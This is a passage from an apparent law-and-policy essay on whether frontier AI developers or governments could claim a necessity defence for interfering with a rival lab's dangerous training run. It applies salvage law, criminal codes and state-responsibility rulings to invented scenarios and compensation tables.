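Publishing everything might teach others how to build the dangerous system, so some of the evidence should go only to the regulator. A company could also delete damaging records, and in the United States its executives can refuse to incriminate themselves, although the company cannot. Since an honest account could increase what the developer owes, the penalty for concealment would have to be larger than that increase. Under Article 18 of the *1989 International Convention on Salvage*, for example, dishonest salvors can lose their entire payment.

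Disclosure itself would cost a frontier developer little, but what it revealed could lead to claims that cost far more.

### Handing control to a public body

A developer that has disabled a rival's computers should not decide when they restart. It should give a public body its access to the rival's system and the means of unlocking it, and make available the engineers who understand what it did. This would prevent a temporary emergency from becoming permanent control. It would also let someone other than the rival's main competitor decide when the emergency had ended and the duty to leave the rival alone applied again.

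Salvors work under similar limits. They must accept help from other salvors when the owner reasonably asks, and a coastal state threatened with pollution can give them directions. Once the ship is safe, they can require the owner to take it back. If the owner unreasonably insists on bringing in another salvor, the first does not lose any reward. A developer should have comparable protection if it refuses to hand over halfway through an operation because the delay would let a dangerous system escape, but it should have to prove that the delay carried that risk.

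A public body that depended on the developer's staff for every decision might have only nominal control. It would need its own experts, or engineers from other companies, to check the staff's advice. It might also have its own interests. For example, the developer's home government could want a foreign rival to stay disabled for years, and the rival's government would have little reason to trust that government. An international body would be more credible if it existed and had enough expertise before the emergency.

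Under this condition, the developer does not have to make a large payment, though it could lose a valuable advantage. Governments would have to pay for a body that might be idle most of the time.

### Compensating according to contribution

The *Vincent* rule would make the developer pay for everything it damaged. Article 18 and Rule D suggest considering everyone's responsibility for the danger. In this invented example, the developer's attack destroys $2 billion of the rival's hardware and costs bystanders $1 billion. A court finds the developer 30% responsible for the danger, the rival 50%, and a third company 20% because it supplied methods the rival used.

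| Company | Responsibility | Share of bystanders' loss | Share of rival's loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Rival | 50% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Third company | 20% | $0.2 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

Under *Vincent*, the developer would owe the whole $3 billion and the third company would owe nothing. Here the third company pays even though it stayed out of the emergency. Bystanders recover their full loss. If the companies cannot pay everyone, bystanders should be paid first, since contributors have a stronger duty to bear the cost.

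Under this arrangement, the developer pays only 30 cents for each dollar of damage it causes, so it has less reason to choose a careful method. Under the York-Antwerp Rules, the parties share only reasonable sacrifices and expenses. The developer could similarly pay the full cost of any damage beyond what the rescue required.

The percentages would be rough. In the *Key Singapore* dispute, the arbitrators disagreed even though they had to compare only two sides' conduct over a single voyage. An AI case might involve a dozen companies and ten years of research. A court would have to treat the percentages as a judgment about responsibility, not a scientific measurement.

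A large developer could probably pay $900 million. Anthropic's share sale raised many times that, though much of the money may already be committed to computing power. An attack that shut down hospitals, banks and factories across several countries could cost more than any developer has. And if the attack failed to prevent the catastrophe, no company could pay for the harm.

Maritime law deals with this partly by capping a salvor's reward, before interest and legal costs, at the value of the property saved. A shipowner can also usually refuse to release cargo until the cargo's owner promises to pay a share of the loss and provides a cash deposit or an insurer's guarantee, as the Comité Maritime International explains. The shipowner can demand this security because it holds the cargo. A rival whose data centre has just been shut down can't do the same, because it holds nothing that belongs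 to the developer.

Developers would therefore have to provide financial security before an emergency. Insurance could cover some of the compensation, but insurers may refuse to cover deliberate attacks or losses large enough to bankrupt the insurer. Alternatively, every frontier developer could pay into a common fund. Companies doing more dangerous work would pay a higher rate, because a flat rate would make careful companies subsidise reckless ones.

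Taxpayers would probably have to cover losses beyond the fund. The salvage treaty does not require people whose lives are saved to pay their rescuer, so taxpayers' money should compensate people the rescue harmed, not reward the developer. The government could take shares in the developer in return, which would let a company short of cash pay over time. But the government would then profit from the developer's success, so it would be a less trustworthy judge of when the developer's rivals could restart.

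### Enforcing the conditions

A criminal court judges whether an attack was justified by the circumstances at the time, so a company's later failure to pay compensation would not make the attack a crime. Prosecutors could offer the company a deferred prosecution agreement, under which they drop the charges if it meets agreed terms. But a company with a strong necessity defence could refuse and go to trial.

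A statute could make breaching the conditions a separate offence and hold the executives responsible for the breach liable. An engineer who helped stop the attack's target from killing people, and who had no say in the company's later decisions, should not lose a defence because the company hid its records or spent the compensation money.

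## Three developers' claims judged from start to finish

In an invented emergency, a foreign AI laboratory is three weeks from starting a training run with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills ten million people. The laboratory has refused to postpone the run, and the only regulator with power over the laboratory needs six months to obtain a court order. Unauthorised interference would stop the run.

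A developer interferes, by whatever means, and the laboratory's run never starts. We assume that the developer meets every other element of necessity, so the case depends only on its own part in creating the danger. Prosecutors in its home country charge it with intentionally interfering with the laboratory's property and with the lesser offence of recklessly damaging it. The verdict depends partly on which of three developers interfered.

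### The long-time leader

The leader has had the most capable models for years. Two years ago, when it was about a year ahead of everyone else, it dropped a public promise to pause if it could not make its models safe. Its directors had just read a memo warning that a careless laboratory might use the company's next methods in a run like this one, and that someone might then have to stop the run without permission. The company developed the methods anyway and published them. Without them, the laboratory would have needed another twelve months to prepare.

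Because the leader is a private company acting on its own initiative, criminal law applies and Article 25 does not. As the defendant in *People v. Sarnie* (California Court of Appeal, 2025) pointed out, California's necessity instruction covers danger to other people as well as to the defendant. The leader may therefore plead necessity based on danger to strangers, but it must also prove that it did not contribute substantially to the emergency.

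The leader cannot prove that, because its work removed the lawful way of stopping the run. With another twelve months, the regulator could have obtained its order with half a year to spare. The memo had predicted that the laboratory would choose to start the run, which weakens any argument that the laboratory acted freely. The leader's nearest competitor was a year behind, so the leader also cannot easily claim that someone else would have published the same methods just as soon.

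The broken promise matters to whether the company was at fault. It does not add to the twelve months, because that figure already includes the work the company did after breaking the promise. The company knew about the risk and could have slowed down for several months without losing its lead, so a jury could well find that it was reckless.

Under a full bar, the leader has no defence, and the court convicts it of the intentional offence. California reaches this result because the leader contributed to the peril, and New York because the leader was at fault. In New York the jury might never consider the defence, because the statute requires the judge to rule first on whether the claimed facts would amount to a defence if proved. The trial judge in *People v. Lemmo* kept a similar claim from the jury.

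Under the Model Penal Code, the court acquits the leader of the intentional offence and convicts it of the reckless one.

Separate punishment leads to the same conviction, but for a different act. Robinson gives the example of a speeding driver who must either hit two pedestrians or swerve into a grocery store. Swerving may be right, but the driver is still guilty of recklessly destroying property, because the speeding created the risk. Similarly, the leader was right to interfere, but it had recklessly created a situation in which somebody would have to damage the laboratory's property. This verdict depends on the memo, which is evidence that the leader foresaw not only a catastrophe but also the need to interfere.

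If the law let the leader act subject to conditions, those conditions should be demanding. The leader should hand control of the interference to the regulator at once, and the leader's permission should end after six months, when the regulator will have had time to get its order. The leader should also suspend its own comparable runs, disclose the memo, give up any profit from the laboratory's delay and pay a large share of the damage.

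### The late entrant

The late entrant began training large models two years ago, after commissioning a forecast that its arrival would not speed anybody up. The forecast was careless because it rested on the assumption that competitors would not react. In fact, the laboratory hurried to keep up and will start its run one month sooner as a result. The entrant has also published safety research, which the laboratory ignored.

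The same criminal law applies. The entrant's contribution was probably not substantial, because without the entrant the run would still have started in about seven weeks, far too soon for the regulator's order. If the regulator had needed only five weeks, the same month would have allowed a lawful rescue instead of an unlawful one, and a jury could reasonably call the entrant's contribution substantial.

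The safety research does not reduce the entrant's contribution, because it did not make this run safer. If the laboratory had used it to cut the risk from 12% to 10%, the research would have prevented 200,000 deaths in expectation. The entrant could then argue that, on balance, it had made this danger smaller.

The entrant was careless about the effect of joining the race but not reckless, because it did not know it was speeding up the laboratory.

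States with a full bar would reach different verdicts on the entrant. California would probably acquit it if it can prove its contribution was small. New York might convict it, if ordinary carelessness counts as fault there. Colorado would convict it under the wording of its statute. Robinson acknowledges that a Colorado court might read a fault requirement into the statute, though he objects to relying on judges to rewrite clear statutes. Even with that requirement, the entrant's carelessness might count against it.

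Under the Model Penal Code, the court acquits the entrant of both charges, because negligence is not enough to prove either.

Separate punishment also leads to an acquittal, because the entrant did not foresee that anybody would have to damage the laboratory's property and broke no law by training its own models.

The company that joined the race late should face lighter conditions than the leader in most respects. It should pay a small share of the damage the rescue required and the full cost of any further damage. But it should hand over control and suspend comparable runs just as the leader would, because joining late doesn't make a dangerous run any safer.

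### The developer acting for a government

The third developer is a small company whose government ordered it to interfere. That government has subsidised frontier AI for ten years, and the subsidies brought the laboratory's run forward by eight months. The company received little of the money and brought the run forward by about a week.

The company's interference counts as an act of the government because the company followed the government's instructions, and the laboratory's home country can bring a complaint to which Article 25 applies. Separately, the company may have to defend itself in a criminal court.

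Without the subsidies, the run would have started in almost nine months, which would have given the regulator enough time. So the government's contribution was substantial, by the same reasoning as the leader's. The government might object that some of the subsidies are ten years old, but Diamond (2021), in *The Impossibility of Noncontribution*, found that no tribunal had limited how far back a state's contribution could go, and several had counted policies from years before the emergency.

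Tribunals disagree on whether the government must also have been at fault. Diamond compares two more rulings on Argentina's financial crisis. In *National Grid* (2008), the tribunal found it enough that the country's policies had created "fertile ground" for the crisis. In *Urbaser* (2016), the tribunal accepted that years of policy had left Argentina vulnerable, but asked whether the government had acted to bring the crisis about or "must have known" its policies would lead to one. It decided that Argentina had not contributed in this sense.

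Subsidising a race surely creates fertile ground for an emergency like this one. But even if ministers had read developers' public warnings and knew that AI might cause a catastrophe, it does not follow that they must have known their subsidies would lead to this emergency. The government would therefore lose under *National Grid* but might win under *Urbaser*. It would probably lose, since most of the Argentine rulings went against the state.

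Diamond suggests that a tribunal could treat a country's breach of international obligations as evidence that it contributed to an emergency, especially if the obligations were meant to prevent that emergency. No court has settled the point. He was writing about pandemics, for which governments have so many duties to prepare that he thinks almost none could satisfy the non-contribution rule. If his suggestion applied to AI, a country that signed a safety treaty and breached it could have a weaker claim of necessity than one that refused to sign.

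The Model Penal Code does not apply to governments. A court that judged the subsidies separately would accept the plea of necessity, and it could condemn the government only if the subsidies themselves had broken a treaty.

The company is in a better position. New York's statute separately justifies conduct "required or authorized by law", regardless of who created the danger. If the company's government had the legal power to give the order, the company would not need to plead necessity in New York. Otherwise, it could still plead necessity, because bringing the run forward by a week is not a substantial contribution to the danger and, assuming it acted carefully, the company was not at fault. A court in the laboratory's country need not accept a foreign government's order and would apply its own rules on necessity.

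Because the government has its own interest in keeping the laboratory shut, it should pay for the losses and hand control to an international body. The company should disclose what it did and stay within the order. If it also took the laboratory's research for itself, necessity would not cover the theft.

### Why the verdicts differ

| Claimant | Full bar | Model Penal Code | Separate punishment | Main conditions |
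|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: 12 months, reckless | Guilty of the intentional offence | Guilty of the reckless offence only | Guilty of the reckless offence, for publishing the methods | Hand over control; suspend similar runs; give up profits; pay a large share |
| Late entrant: 1 month, careless | Probably acquitted in California; may be guilty in New York | Acquitted | Acquitted | Hand over control; suspend similar runs; pay a small share |
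| Company under orders: 1 week, no fault | Acquitted in California and New York | Acquitted | Acquitted | Disclose its actions; stay within the order |
| Its government: 8 months, fault disputed | Plea probably fails under Article 25 | Does not apply | Plea succeeds; subsidies were lawful | Pay for losses; hand control to an international body |

The leader is guilty of a crime under every rule, but the crime is more serious under a full bar, while under the Model Penal Code it matches the leader's recklessness. Alexander, who would judge each act as of the time it was committed, thinks the Code comes "close to right".

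The court convicts the leader of the same crime under the Code and under Robinson's approach, but the Code bases the conviction on interfering with the laboratory and Robinson bases it on having published the methods. If the late entrant had stopped the run while the leader did nothing, the court would still convict the leader under Robinson's approach, but under the Code or a full bar the leader would not need a defence to these charges.

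California and New York disagree about the late entrant because its contribution was small but careless.

The government may have broken international law even though the company that carried out its order committed no crime. These verdicts are consistent because each court considers only what the party before it contributed to the peril. Following the order does not make the company responsible for the government's conduct over the eight months, and the government cannot defend itself by citing the company's conduct during the week.

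The Model Penal Code column is the least likely to match a real verdict, because Hoffheimer found that the Code's version of necessity is rarely in force.

### Changing one fact at a time

If a public agency that had no part in the danger could lawfully stop the run in time, all the necessity claims would fail under every rule, because there would be a lawful alternative. The company under orders could still argue that the law authorised its act, but its government could no longer show that sabotage was the only way.

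The verdicts would be the same if the uninvolved actor were a private firm that would also have to break the law, because someone else's crime is not a lawful alternative. But a full bar would do less harm in that case, because the firm could save the people at risk. The leader would need a good reason not to let the firm act first.

Now suppose that nobody could have foreseen the emergency. The leader's memo does not exist, and the run is dangerous only because of a discovery the laboratory made last month. The leader would then be innocent under the Model Penal Code and under separate punishment. It would probably be innocent in New York too, unless the court treated its broken promise as sufficient fault. California would still convict it, because it would have contributed just as much to the emergency. The late entrant would probably be innocent in New York as well.

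The government would also have a better case. According to Diamond, the *Urbaser* tribunal pointed to decisions before the crisis that showed no recognisable threat on the scale of what followed. But the government would still lose on a literal reading of Article 25, which does not mention foresight.

It makes much less difference if the laboratory contributed more than anyone else. Even if its research had brought the run forward by three years, the leader would still have brought it forward by twelve months, and California's test is whether the defendant's contribution was substantial, not whether it was the largest. New York's test concerns only the defendant's fault. The government might benefit if a tribunal followed Remiro Brotóns, who seemed to require that a state's contribution outweigh all other causes.

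The laboratory's larger role would mainly affect compensation. If a court raised its share of responsibility from 40% to 70%, the laboratory would bear 70% of its own losses, and the other contributors would owe it less. Bystanders should still recover their losses in full.

Finally, suppose stopping the run would leave the claimant with a monopoly. None of the rules in the table refers to what the claimant gains, so the verdicts stay the same as long as the claimant honestly believed the interference was necessary. In a real trial, the prospect of a monopoly would be a strong reason to doubt that belief.

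The gain would change the leader's verdict if it had been the purpose of the leader's earlier conduct. If the leader published its methods hoping that the laboratory would misuse them and give the leader an excuse to interfere, Robinson would convict the leader of the intentional offence. But the Model Penal Code, read literally, would let the leader keep its defence.

A claimant that gains a monopoly should face stricter conditions, however little it contributed to the danger. The late entrant would pay for only a small share of the damage, but it should have to give up the profits from its monopoly and perhaps delay its next model. Otherwise, the company with the lightest conditions could gain the most from the emergency.

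### Errors in judging such claims

Hindsight can easily distort the judgment of this claim. The run never started, so nobody will ever know whether it would have caused the catastrophe. At a 10% risk, nine out of ten such justified acts would stop a harmless run. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that the developer was wrong to interfere.

The leader's twelve months, the government's eight and the entrant's one also cannot simply be added to give a total of 21. If the subsidies paid for some of the leader's research, the leader's and the government's figures may include some of the same months.

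An AI researcher can estimate that the leader brought the run forward by twelve months, but whether that is "substantial" is a legal question. The Enron tribunal made the mistake of relying on an economist's opinion to answer a similar legal question.

Judges could also mistake a developer's warning about a risk for a contribution to it. The leader's memo is strong evidence of what its directors foresaw, but writing it did not make the run happen any sooner. A company that published the same methods without writing a memo would have contributed just as much.

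A developer's conduct during the emergency can count as well as its earlier conduct. According to Diamond, the *National Grid* tribunal also counted what Argentina did during the crisis, because it made the effects worse. If the leader learned of the run three months ago and kept quiet to protect its share price, that silence should be assessed too.

Many judges may also think they must either reject the claim or excuse everything. Diamond notes that the Argentine tribunals mostly reached all-or-nothing conclusions about contribution. But a criminal court may be able to convict the leader of a lesser offence, and a legislature could attach conditions to its permission to act. An acquittal for stopping the run would not settle whether the leader should have published the methods.
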